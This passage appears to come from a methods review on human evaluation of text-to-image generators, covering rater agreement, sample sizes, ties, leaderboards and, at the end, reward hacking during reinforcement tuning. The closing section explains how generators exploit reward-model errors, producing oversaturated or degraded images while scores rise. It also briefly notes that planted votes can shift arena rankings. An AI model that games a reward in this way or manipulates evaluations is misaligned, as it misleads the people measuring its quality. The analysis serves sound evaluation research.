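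If raters can't call a tie, those who see no difference have to guess, which adds noise, but allowing ties lets hurried raters avoid the difficult pairs. How the analysis treats ties can also change the result. Suppose raters prefer the tuned model on 35% of pairs and the original on 20%, and call 45% ties. The tuned model wins 64% of the decided pairs, but only 35% of all pairs. Wiles and colleagues required a model to be chosen more often than both its rival and the "unsure" option, so neither model would win under their rule. A paper should report all three percentages.

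### Wording the questions

Asking raters about image quality and prompt fidelity separately is the simplest way to find out what changed. In *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), raters choose image A, image B or a tie separately for prompt fidelity, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality. For prompt fidelity, they get a checklist of the prompt's requirements and are told to ignore style. Raters in *Alchemist* (2025) compare images on prompt fidelity, attractiveness, amount of detail and number of defects. A separate question about defects is useful after reinforcement tuning because a generator's images can become more attractive and still have errors such as extra fingers.

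Papers can use the same name for different criteria. Otani and colleagues use "fidelity" for how much an image looks like a real photograph and "alignment" for how well it matches the prompt. *Alchemist* uses "fidelity" to refer to defects.

Precise wording helps raters agree. Otani and colleagues tested two versions of their questions on 200 images, half of them real photographs. One version asked about general quality and used general labels. The other asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated and described the degrees of prompt fidelity more exactly. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The precise version raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for image quality and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt fidelity.

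For image quality, however, the new wording also changed what raters were judging. An image can look real and still be dull, and it makes no sense to ask whether a watercolour looks like a photograph. Higher agreement is useful only if the question still measures what the study is meant to find out.

Even questions about the same property can give opposite results. Wiles and colleagues had people judge prompt fidelity in several formats. Their results for Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, show the effect of both the format and the prompts:

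| Prompts and format | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Prompts from existing datasets* | | |
| Judging the prompt word by word | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| One overall rating | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Yes/no questions about each element | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| *Prompts designed to cover skills* | | |
| Judging the prompt word by word | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One overall rating | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Yes/no questions about each element | 0.78 | 0.68 |

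On the prompts from existing datasets, Imagen is worse in two rating formats and better in the third, but on the other prompts it is better in all three. Wiles and colleagues also compared these ratings with side-by-side choices. Even after they removed prompts on which raters disagreed a lot, the ratings in each format predicted the preferred image only about 70% of the time.

### Overall preference or a list of requirements

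A question such as "Which image do you prefer?" lets raters consider everything they care about, including things the researchers didn't think to ask about. The answer is also the closest to what a user wants to know when choosing a generator. However, it doesn't show whether an image won despite a mistake, such as showing two apples when the prompt asked for three.

Yes/no questions about each element would catch the missing apple. Elfatairy and colleagues used this approach to test whether generators follow negations. Three raters from a pool of 36 labelled each of 600 images, answering one question for each object and each statement in the prompt. For "a non-wooden bench", they said whether the bench was wooden, and the correct answer was "no". The majority answer decided each element, and an image passed only if every element was right. 34.3% of the images passed.

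Positively worded questions spare raters from untangling double negatives, but when a prompt excludes something, the scoring must count "no" as correct. In one example from Wiles and colleagues, the prompt ruled out cars, but the question generated from it asked whether there were cars. Three images that got full marks in the word-by-word and overall formats scored only 0.5 in the yes/no format.

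Some indirect evidence suggests that preferences and lists of requirements can diverge. Elfatairy and colleagues compared scores from the preference model PickScore with the share of elements that their raters marked as correct. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.49 for prompts with a single positive statement, but −0.02 for prompts with a single negated one. PickScore may handle negation poorly, so this doesn't prove that people ignore negation when they choose an image.

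One of the model judges tested on both kinds of question, Qwen3-VL-32B, agreed with the human labels much better when it answered questions about each element (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.74) than when it judged the whole prompt at once (0.48). The human raters answered only the element questions, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

Researchers who use a list of requirements must still decide how to combine the answers. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave generators exam-style drawing tasks and had a model judge check each requirement. Under its strict rule, a single mistake fails the image, and Seedream 4.5 beat FLUX.2 max by 12.3% to 8.6%. With partial credit, FLUX.2 max led by 61.6 to 59.5. The same reversal could happen with human answers, so researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

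If a study asks raters for both an overall preference and a checklist of mistakes, it should ask for the preference first. The checklist draws attention to mistakes that raters might otherwise have missed, which could change which image they prefer. Using a separate group of raters for each question would avoid the problem entirely.

### Choosing raters and finding out what they miss

Raters can be members of the public, paid crowd workers or trained assessors. Members of the public are best for learning what the public prefers, while trained assessors are better at finding defects. *Alchemist* used trained assessors, who had to pass a test before starting. For *EVALALIGN* (2024), the researchers interviewed candidates and ran trial rounds. After each round, they measured agreement and met with the raters. Four experts later checked a random sample of 1,000 annotated images.

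Crowd workers have a financial incentive to finish quickly. Otani and colleagues tested several ways of screening workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the same questions for each. Workers rated realism from 1 to 5, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely their ratings agreed.

| Screening | Median time per task | Agreement | Realism of Stable Diffusion images | Realism of real photographs |
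| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced workers | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Also passed a short skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least-screened workers were the fastest and gave the generated images by far the highest scores. As a result, the score gap between real and generated images was 0.97 points for this group and 1.93 for the "Masters". This is most likely because hurried raters overlook flaws, although the groups may also have differed in other ways. They could easily miss any subtle defects that tuning introduces.

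People may miss wrong counts, small text and distorted hands because a quick look at the whole image won't reveal them, although these results don't show which flaws people miss. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a collection of about 40,000 labelled images from 20 generators, shows that generated images match their prompts relatively poorly on counting, shape and activity. People found these mistakes when they checked individual elements, and might have missed them in a quick comparison.

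A study can measure how often raters notice errors by including some images with known errors. For example, researchers could take a correct picture of four boats, remove one boat and count how many raters notice. They could also use such images to identify raters who aren't paying attention.

Raters might also give an attractive image too much credit for prompt fidelity. Otani and colleagues' main study provides some evidence against a very strong effect. On ordinary photo captions, raters gave LAFITE the lowest average realism score of the four generators (1.77) but the second-highest prompt fidelity score (3.73). A smaller effect is still possible, and it would matter when two versions of a generator are almost equally faithful to the prompt.

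### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters will agree on some pairs by luck, so the percentage of agreement makes their judgments look more alike than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose they agree on 80% of pairs, never call a tie, and each pick model A 70% of the time. By chance, both would pick A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

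Kappa also depends on how one-sided the result is. If the raters still agreed on 80% of pairs but each picked model A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. This would look like a failed study even though both raters strongly preferred model A, so a low kappa is hard to interpret without the win rate.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters per image. Yin and colleagues had 15 people label the colour and background in 300 images, with three raters per image and "unclear" allowed as an answer. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for colour and 0.64 for background. All three raters gave the same answer for colour on 62% of images and for background on 54%. In a second study with 1,000 images, kappa was 0.70.

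Elfatairy and colleagues obtained almost the same kappa, 0.72, but their raters were unanimous on 85% of questions. Raters agree by chance more often on a yes/no question than on a choice from a list of colours, so the same kappa requires a higher percentage agreement. Their kappa was 0.73 for positive statements and only 0.60 for negated ones, even though the raters saw every question in positive form.

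Raters probably agree less on questions about preference than on these factual ones. The closest comparison in Wiles and colleagues' study is the side-by-side choice, in which raters picked the image that better matched the prompt. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on the other, and removing prompts that were hard to judge raised it only to 0.47 and 0.54. In Otani and colleagues' pilot, the question about general quality had an alpha of just 0.18. An open question about preference gives raters even more freedom, so agreement may be lower still.

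Agreement also depends on the images. In Otani and colleagues' main study, alpha for realism was 0.41 on ordinary photo captions but 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. They suggest that the difficult prompts made the images harder to judge. The images for the photo captions also included real photographs, which probably raised agreement because they are easy to tell from bad generated images. A comparison between a generator and its tuned copy has no such easy cases, so a fairly low alpha would be normal even with careful raters.

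### Taste and carelessness

Low agreement can also come from real differences in taste. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people prefer the tuned model's image, and nobody would change their answer if asked again. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance for a 60–40 split, so kappa would be 0 even though no rater was careless and the 60% preference is real.

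Showing raters a few pairs twice, with the sides swapped, helps show whether they disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while raters with different tastes will repeat their own choices. Some inconsistency is normal when two images are almost equally good.

A majority vote hides differences in taste. In the same example, if three people rated each pair and the majority decided, the tuned model would win 65% of pairs, although only 60% of people preferred its images. Publishing the individual answers avoids this exaggeration.

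Raters may also have different uses in mind for an image. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024) describes a study of this with nine raters in three groups. Each group judged images from one third of 1,338 prompts for use in a presentation, another third as phone backgrounds and the rest as T-shirt designs. The assignments rotated so that every prompt was tested with all three uses. The rotation keeps a strict group from making one use look worse overall, but on any single prompt, a difference in ratings between uses could still come from differences between the groups. In an ordinary comparison, stating the intended use in the question should remove some of the disagreement.

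How much agreement to aim for depends on what raters are asked to judge. *EVALALIGN* argues that the standards for judging prompt fidelity and defects are universal, so raters shouldn't differ much. This is reasonable when they are checking whether an image shows the right number of apples. But training people until they agree on which image is more beautiful would replace their tastes with the researchers'.

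Even a criterion that seems objective can mean different things to different people. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) warns that averages probably hide some of the differences in how raters understood the criteria. It also recommends having several raters from each region do the same task, because with only one, an apparent regional difference could just be that person's opinion.

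## How much a small human study can establish

Papers usually give the size of a human study as the number of responses it collected. But 1,000 responses from 40 people who all judge the same 25 pairs of images provide much less evidence than 1,000 responses from 1,000 people who each judge a different pair.

### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth 100

A rater's judgments tend to resemble each other, because someone who likes saturated colours will like them on every prompt. Judgments on the same prompt also resemble each other, because all the raters see the same two images. If the tuned generator happens to draw a hand with six fingers, most raters will vote against that image.

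Two correlations describe this. The rater correlation, $\rho_r$, is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between raters. The prompt correlation, $\rho_p$, is the share that comes from differences between prompts. Together they determine the design effect, the factor by which the repetition inflates the variance of the win rate. If every rater sees every prompt, it is

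$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m_r - 1)\,\rho_r + (m_p - 1)\,\rho_p$$

where $m_r$ is the number of judgments per rater and $m_p$ is the number per prompt. The formula extends a simpler one for a single kind of repetition, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies to repeated runs of the same programming task. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise.

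In a hypothetical study, 40 raters each judge the same 25 prompts and produce a 50% win rate. If the 1,000 judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points. But suppose the correlation is 0.05 between judgments by the same rater and 0.20 between judgments of the same prompt. The design effect is then 1 + 24 × 0.05 + 39 × 0.20 = 10, so the study is about as precise as one with 100 independent judgments, and its margin of error is about 10 points. The table compares this design with others under the same assumed correlations.

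| Design | Judgments | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 raters, all judging the same 25 prompts | 1,000 | 10.0 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 80 raters, all judging the same 25 prompts | 2,000 | 18.0 | 111 | 9.3 |
| 40 raters, all judging the same 50 prompts | 2,000 | 11.3 | 178 | 7.4 |
| 40 raters, 200 prompts, 5 raters per prompt | 1,000 | 3.0 | 333 | 5.4 |
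| 40 raters, 1,000 prompts, 1 rater per prompt | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 | 4.6 |

Doubling the raters hardly helps, while spreading the original 1,000 judgments over more prompts halves the margin at no extra cost in rating time. The reason is easier to see if the variance is split into its sources. As a fraction of the variance of a single judgment, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{\rho_r}{\text{raters}} + \frac{\rho_p}{\text{prompts}} + \frac{1 - \rho_r - \rho_p}{\text{judgments}} = \frac{0.05}{40} + \frac{0.20}{25} + \frac{0.75}{1000} = 0.01$$

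The prompts contribute 0.008 of the 0.01. Even an unlimited number of raters would not reduce that part, so the margin would never fall below 8.8 points.

This margin applies to the claim that people prefer one generator on prompts of this kind in general. For a claim about only these 25 pairs of images, the margin doesn't include the prompt term and is about 4 points. But few readers care about 25 particular pairs, and even on the same prompts, new starting noise would produce different images and perhaps a different winner.

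### Finding realistic correlations

The values of 0.05 and 0.20 are assumptions, but published studies give some idea of the real values. The prompt correlation is the correlation between two raters' answers about the same pair of images. When there are two possible answers, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha estimate almost the same quantity, so a study that reports either one has roughly reported its prompt correlation.

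*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.49, with ties as a third answer, for three annotators who compared versions of an image generator on 400 pairs. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, reports an alpha of 0.27. The assumed 0.20 may therefore be too low. With 0.49, the invented study would be worth only 47 independent judgments, though agreement may be lower for two similar versions of a generator. High agreement between raters is usually a good sign, but it also means that an extra rater on the same pair adds little.

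*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, assumes in its sample-size plan a correlation of 0.50 between two raters who label the same items. Adding the second rater therefore reduces the variance by 25%, instead of the 50% that independent ratings would give.

The rater correlation is harder to estimate for image preferences. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses ratings of generated text, and attributes 29.1% of the variance from random factors to differences between annotators and 7.3% to differences in item difficulty. A pairwise comparison should have a much lower rater correlation, because a strict rater is equally strict about both images. Raters' tastes still differ, so there's no reason to expect the correlation to be zero.

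The text study, which had three annotators and 290 items, concluded that only more annotators could make the benchmark reliable, the opposite of the invented study's conclusion. Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank varied from first to last. With 290 items, the study would have needed 27 annotators to reach the usual threshold for reliability. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends more annotators per item, based on simulations that track which annotator gave which answers.

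The two conclusions are compatible, because whether it is better to add raters or items depends on which of the first two terms in the variance formula is larger. In the text study, 0.291 divided by 3 annotators is far larger than 0.073 divided by 290 items. In the invented study, 0.20 divided by 25 prompts is larger than 0.05 divided by 40 raters.

Small panels are common in image research, too. Each of the two comparisons in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer* has 200 prompts and three annotators. With a prompt correlation of 0.49 and no rater correlation, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A rater correlation of 0.05 would raise it to about 14, because each annotator gave 200 of the 600 judgments.

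*FestDPO* (2026) describes a method for tuning fast generators and includes a human study. Fifteen people rated images from four generators for 80 prompts on two criteria, giving 9,600 ratings. Comparing any two generators on one criterion therefore uses 1,200 pairs of ratings, which carry about as much information as 155 independent judgments under the correlations assumed above. All 15 raters gave FestDPO the highest average on both criteria, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two of them. However, the raters were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers, and they all saw the same 80 prompts.

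### How many judgments a preference needs

A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose people truly prefer the tuned generator in a share $p$ of decisive judgments, meaning those that aren't ties. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent decisive judgments needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

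This formula gives 194 judgments for a 60:40 preference and 783 for 55:45, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler version for 90% power, $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$, which comes to 263 and about 1,050 judgments.

These figures are for independent judgments. With the assumed correlations, a 25-prompt study can't provide the equivalent of 194 of them, however many raters it uses, because its effective sample size can't exceed 125. If each rater judged 25 prompts that nobody else saw, the design effect would be 2.2. Detecting a 60:40 preference would then take about 430 judgments from 17 raters, and detecting a 55:45 preference would take about 1,720 from 69 raters.

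Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate $p$ and work out the size of the full study. In the worked example, a 56% win rate in 50 pilot judgments means the full study needs about 731. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true preference could be 70%, which would need only 66 judgments, or below 50%, which would mean raters prefer the other generator. It is safer to choose the smallest preference that would matter and plan the study to detect it.

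Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose raters truly prefer one generator 55% of the time and the effective sample size is 100. The win rate has to reach about 60% to be significant, so any significant result in favour of the better generator shows at least double its true lead over 50%. About one study in six would produce such a result, with an average win rate of about 62%. If researchers mostly publish significant results, readers will see win rates near 62% instead of the true 55%. A surprisingly large win in a small study is therefore a good reason to repeat the study with new prompts.

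### Ties

An analysis can leave ties out or count each one as half a win for each generator. If raters prefer generator A on 45% of pairs, prefer B on 25% and call 30% ties, A's win rate is 64% without the ties and 60% with them split.

The evidence that A is better is equally strong whether ties are dropped or counted as half-wins, provided the analysis accounts for the smaller spread in the half-win scores. With ties dropped, A's win rate is 64%. By Lee's formula, 90% power then takes about 129 decisive judgments, and raters would have to look at 184 pairs to produce them. With ties counted as half-wins, the win rate is 60% and the formula gives 263 pairs. That number is too high because the formula assumes that every judgment is a win or a loss. Correcting for the smaller spread brings it down to 184.

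Lee found that ties were more common when two systems were closely matched. In a large collection of votes on chatbots, the median tie rate was 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% over those whose win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%. A study comparing a tuned generator with its original is likely to produce many ties, so it needs to show raters more pairs to compensate.

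*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), on a method that rewrites prompts, reports ties thoroughly. Fifteen annotators compared images for 2,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The paper gives the lead over all prompts with a 95% interval, and a significance test that excludes tied prompts. The researchers also repeated the study without a tie option. A result that holds in all three analyses can't be an artefact of how they counted ties.

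### Margins from the study's own data

The correlations are unknown before a study, but its data can be used to estimate the margin afterwards. The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with new people and new prompts. For the invented study, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40 raters at random from the original 40, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
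2. Draw 25 prompts from the original 25 in the same way.
3. Collect the drawn raters' judgments on the drawn prompts. If a rater appears twice and a prompt three times, that judgment counts six times.
4. Calculate the win rate, and repeat the whole process several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates is the interval.

The margin depends heavily on what is drawn. In the invented study, drawing individual judgments would give a margin of about 3 points, drawing only raters about 4, and drawing only prompts about 9. Drawing both raters and prompts would give slightly more than 10, a little wider than the true margin because the method counts some of the remaining noise more than once.

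Published confidence intervals often leave out variation between prompts, between annotators, or both. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer* resampled prompts, so its intervals cover new prompts but the same three annotators. *WorldJen* resampled 2,696 individual votes from seven annotators. Its intervals are probably too narrow, and even so they overlap for three of the six video generators. Yin and colleagues were more careful in their audit of colour changes. They had 12,288 labels per model but resampled the 48 objects named in the prompts, because shifts for the same object were correlated (0.184).

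Resampling can't make up for having only three raters. One draw in nine would consist of the same person three times, and no calculation can show how a fourth person would have voted.

A simpler approach is to average the judgments for each prompt and use the number of prompts as the sample size. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* uses a similar method, but takes the majority answer for each prompt instead of the average, so its sample size is 2,000 prompts rather than 30,000 individual answers. This approach doesn't account for how the results might change with a different panel of raters, though that matters less with 15 raters than with three.

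### Several questions and inconclusive answers

Each extra question raters answer about the images adds another chance of a false positive. If two generators are equally good and a study tests four unrelated questions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. *Alchemist* tested its four criteria independently in this way.

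The Holm method corrects for testing several questions at once. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each to its own threshold. With four questions, the smallest has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Alternatively, the researchers can name one main question before they collect data and treat the others as exploratory.

The supplementary material for *GRPO-Guard*, a modification of Flow-GRPO meant to limit reward hacking, describes a study in which people compared 100 pairs of images on each of two tasks and answered three questions about them, giving six results. The description doesn't include the number of raters or any margins. With 100 independent judgments and no ties, a win rate would have to reach 61% to be statistically significant on its own, and about 64% to pass the strictest step of a correction for six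 tests. *GRPO-Guard* reports a clear advantage in image quality and overall quality, which could well be real, but readers can't check how much of it might be due to chance.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two generators are equal. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) describes Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 as "significantly better or not worse" than all the other models, based on tests for a difference. In the "not worse" cases, those tests show only that the study didn't detect a difference. If the invented study found a 50% win rate, its interval would run from 40% to 60%, which would include a real 58:42 preference in either direction.

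To support a claim that two generators are equal, researchers first have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, say 5 points either side of 50%, and then show that the plausible range lies within those limits. If the generators really are equal, a study needs about 860 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of showing this, so showing that tuning did no harm can take more data than showing that it helped. It also helps to report the smallest preference the study had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 64:36 with an effective sample size of 100.

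### What earlier studies suggest about size

Otani and colleagues tested how many prompts a consistent ranking requires. From 1,000 photo captions with ratings for four generators, they repeatedly drew smaller sets and checked how much the average scores moved. They concluded that a consistent ranking takes more than 100 prompts, although elsewhere in the paper they put it at more than 500 samples. Even the closest two generators were 0.37 points apart on the five-point realism scale. If a tuned generator differed from the original by 0.1 points and the ratings varied just as much, measuring the gap with the same relative precision would take about 14 times as many prompts. Generating both versions' images from the same starting noise should reduce that number.

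Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 generated images. In samples with only a few ratings per image, the generated images sometimes scored higher than the photographs on prompt fidelity. To keep a few workers from dominating the results, they limited each worker to 250 judgments in the main study.

Many studies use three raters per image, but that number has a weaker basis. In *ImagenHub* (2023), ten people rated 15 images from Midjourney. The average score stayed near 0.70 however many raters were included, so the researchers settled on three. But a stable average over those 15 images can still be far from the average over another 15, and one generator's score is little help in deciding how many raters it takes to tell two generators apart.

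Google used far more judgments for *Imagen 3* (2024), collecting 2,500 ratings for each comparison of two models on one question and one prompt set. The researchers considered this a good compromise between cost and reliability. DrawBench, one of the prompt sets, has only 200 prompts, so each prompt got about 12 ratings. With a correlation of 0.20 between ratings of the same prompt, the 2,500 ratings are equivalent to about 760 independent ones. The margin of error is then 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2 if all the ratings were treated as independent.

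Lee also analysed Pick-a-Pic, the collection of human choices used to train PickScore. It had 5,016 cases in which two models were compared on the same prompt with at least ten decisive judgments. In 14.2% of these, the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and the median gap from 50% in that group was 4.5 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,300 judgments by Lee's formula, though the paper gives 1,600. These figures are rough, since a win rate based on ten judgments can easily be off by 30 points.

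Using similar prompts can reduce the number of judgments a study needs. When Lee compared the same pairs of chatbots on open voting and on a fixed set of tasks, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts under open voting. But results from a fixed set apply only to tasks like those in it.

### Public voting leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect far more votes than any research group could afford. On LMArena, for example, a user enters a prompt, sees images from two unnamed generators and picks one. The site turns the votes into ratings, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that generator $i$ beats generator $j$ is

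$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is a generator's strength, and $\sigma$ is the same function that preference models use in training. The displayed numbers are usually on the Elo scale from chess, where a 70-point lead means a 60% win rate and a 35-point lead means 55%.

A large crowd solves much of the sampling problem. With thousands of voters, individual quirks have little effect on the result, and most voters bring their own prompts. In the chatbot votes that Lee analysed, over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. Allowing for repeated prompts didn't widen Lee's margins of error at all, which was inevitable because almost no prompts were repeated. The finding therefore can't be extended to studies with 25 fixed prompts, or to people who vote many times.

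Even so, the order at the top can be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking of chatbots. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two out of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. They confirmed the changes by recalculating the ratings after each removal, but they chose the votes for their influence, and losing a few at random would rarely matter. This suggests that the top two models were practically tied, and the same would apply to two image generators with nearly equal ratings.

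Collecting more votes doesn't correct an unsuitable mix of prompts, such as one in which hardly anyone asks for an exact number of objects. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, the new method's lead in prompt fidelity was 10 to 11 points larger on prompts with the most relations between objects than on those with the fewest. Results also varied with the task in *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which used a model judge to compare image editing systems. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 came second on basic edits but seventh on edits that combine several reference images. *GenArena* also used LMArena's ranking as the human standard for testing its judge, so a judge would score higher for sharing any bias in the votes.

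Careless votes pull results towards 50%. If one vote in five is random, a true 60% preference appears as 58%, and detecting it takes more than 1.5 times as many votes. The crowd can supply those votes, but the reported preference will still be too small. Deliberate manipulation is more serious. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes could change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

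A taste that most voters share is harder to deal with because it doesn't average out. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces, two real and two generated, after telling them that all were generated. Between the two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality and not aesthetic preference, though the effect was weaker then. The researchers assumed that the real images were of similar quality, so some of the attractive faces may have been in better photographs.

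They then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When the generated faces were more attractive, they led the real photographs by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to a 67% win rate. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller margin, they led by about 12 points. Mannering and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 points for each rating, calculated by reordering the same people's choices 10,000 times. This doesn't include the uncertainty from having asked only 47 people. Repeating the simulation more times also wouldn't reduce the advantage of attractive faces.

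## When an external reward rises and the images get worse

A widely shared taste for attractive faces can put the wrong generator at the top of a leaderboard, but the same bias in an external reward changes the generator itself, because reinforcement tuning makes high-scoring images more common. The reward can then keep rising while the images get worse. Each round of tuning selects images partly because of the reward's errors. Over many rounds, the generator also starts producing new kinds of images, on which those errors may be much larger.

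### Selection: how much of the gain is real

An image's reward can be written as its true quality plus an error:

$$R = Q + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is whatever the reward was meant to measure, and the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed among the images for one prompt. If an image's reward is above the average $\bar{R}$, its quality is on average above $\bar{Q}$ by

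$$\text{expected real gain} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(R - \bar{R})$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If they are equal, the fraction is one half, so only half of a selected gain in reward is real.

Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point in a group of 24 images. The image with the highest reward will on average score about 2.75 points above the group's mean, but its quality will be only about 1.4 points above the mean. A perfect judge would pick an image 1.95 points better than the mean.

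Equal variances are a generous assumption because they imply that the reward orders 75% of image pairs correctly, while the best aesthetic judge in Liang and colleagues' tests ordered 61% correctly. If the other assumptions hold, 61% accuracy means that only about 11% of a selected gain is real. This conversion is rough because human choices also contain errors and the pairs in those tests came from different generators.

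The share of the score gain that reflects real improvement can also fall during tuning. Once a generator draws the right number of boats almost every time, the images in a group differ little in what the reward was meant to measure, but the scorer still makes mistakes. If the variance of those errors is four times the variance in quality, only a fifth of the score gain from selection is real.

However, selecting images by reward doesn't make them worse if the reward's errors are independent of quality. The chosen images are still better than average, though by less than you would expect from their rewards. For selection to lower quality, the errors would have to raise the rewards of bad images so much that reward went up as quality went down. That may be rare among the images an untuned generator makes, but tuning changes which images the generator makes.

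### Search: images the reward model has never seen

A preference model learns from people's choices between existing images. Its training corrected many of its errors on such images, but couldn't correct errors on images that no generator was making yet. Each tuning update moves the generator a little towards whatever the reward overvalues, and the updated generator makes the next round's images. Errors that vary randomly from image to image mostly cancel out over thousands of updates, but an error that is the same for every prompt, such as scoring bright colours too highly, pushes the generator in the same direction each time.

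Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image completely changes a classifier's output. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and measured the reward's sharpness, meaning how far it falls when an image changes slightly in the worst direction. During training, higher sharpness was correlated with lower scores from two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67).

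This fits the idea that tuning finds weak spots in the reward model, but it isn't strong evidence. Anything else that changed steadily during training could produce similar correlations, and the two stand-ins for human preference are reward models themselves. The tuning methods that Kim and Sim studied also pass the reward model's gradient back into the generator, so the training program can use it to work out how to change each pixel to raise the score. Flow-GRPO uses only the scores, so it finds weak spots by trial and error.

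Prompts also differ in how high their rewards can go. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found clearly different reward ranges. They argue that a loss with one target for all prompts causes reward hacking. But as printed, that loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and the constant doesn't affect the direction of training. A simpler version of the argument seems sound. Once a prompt's images are about as good as they can be, only scoring errors can raise their reward further.

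The damage may not appear at first. When Ba and colleagues tuned a generator with only CLIP as the reward, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% after 200 steps, and the score from the preference model HPS had hardly changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the HPS score had fallen 2.8% and another preference model's score had fallen 4.4%.

### Small gaps and full-sized updates

Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation can make selection errors matter more, because it magnifies tiny differences between rewards. For example, rewards of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 give the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as rewards of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35.

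Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev with two rewards, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. They think the images got worse sooner with HPSv2 because it gives more similar scores to the images in a group. But the two reward models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

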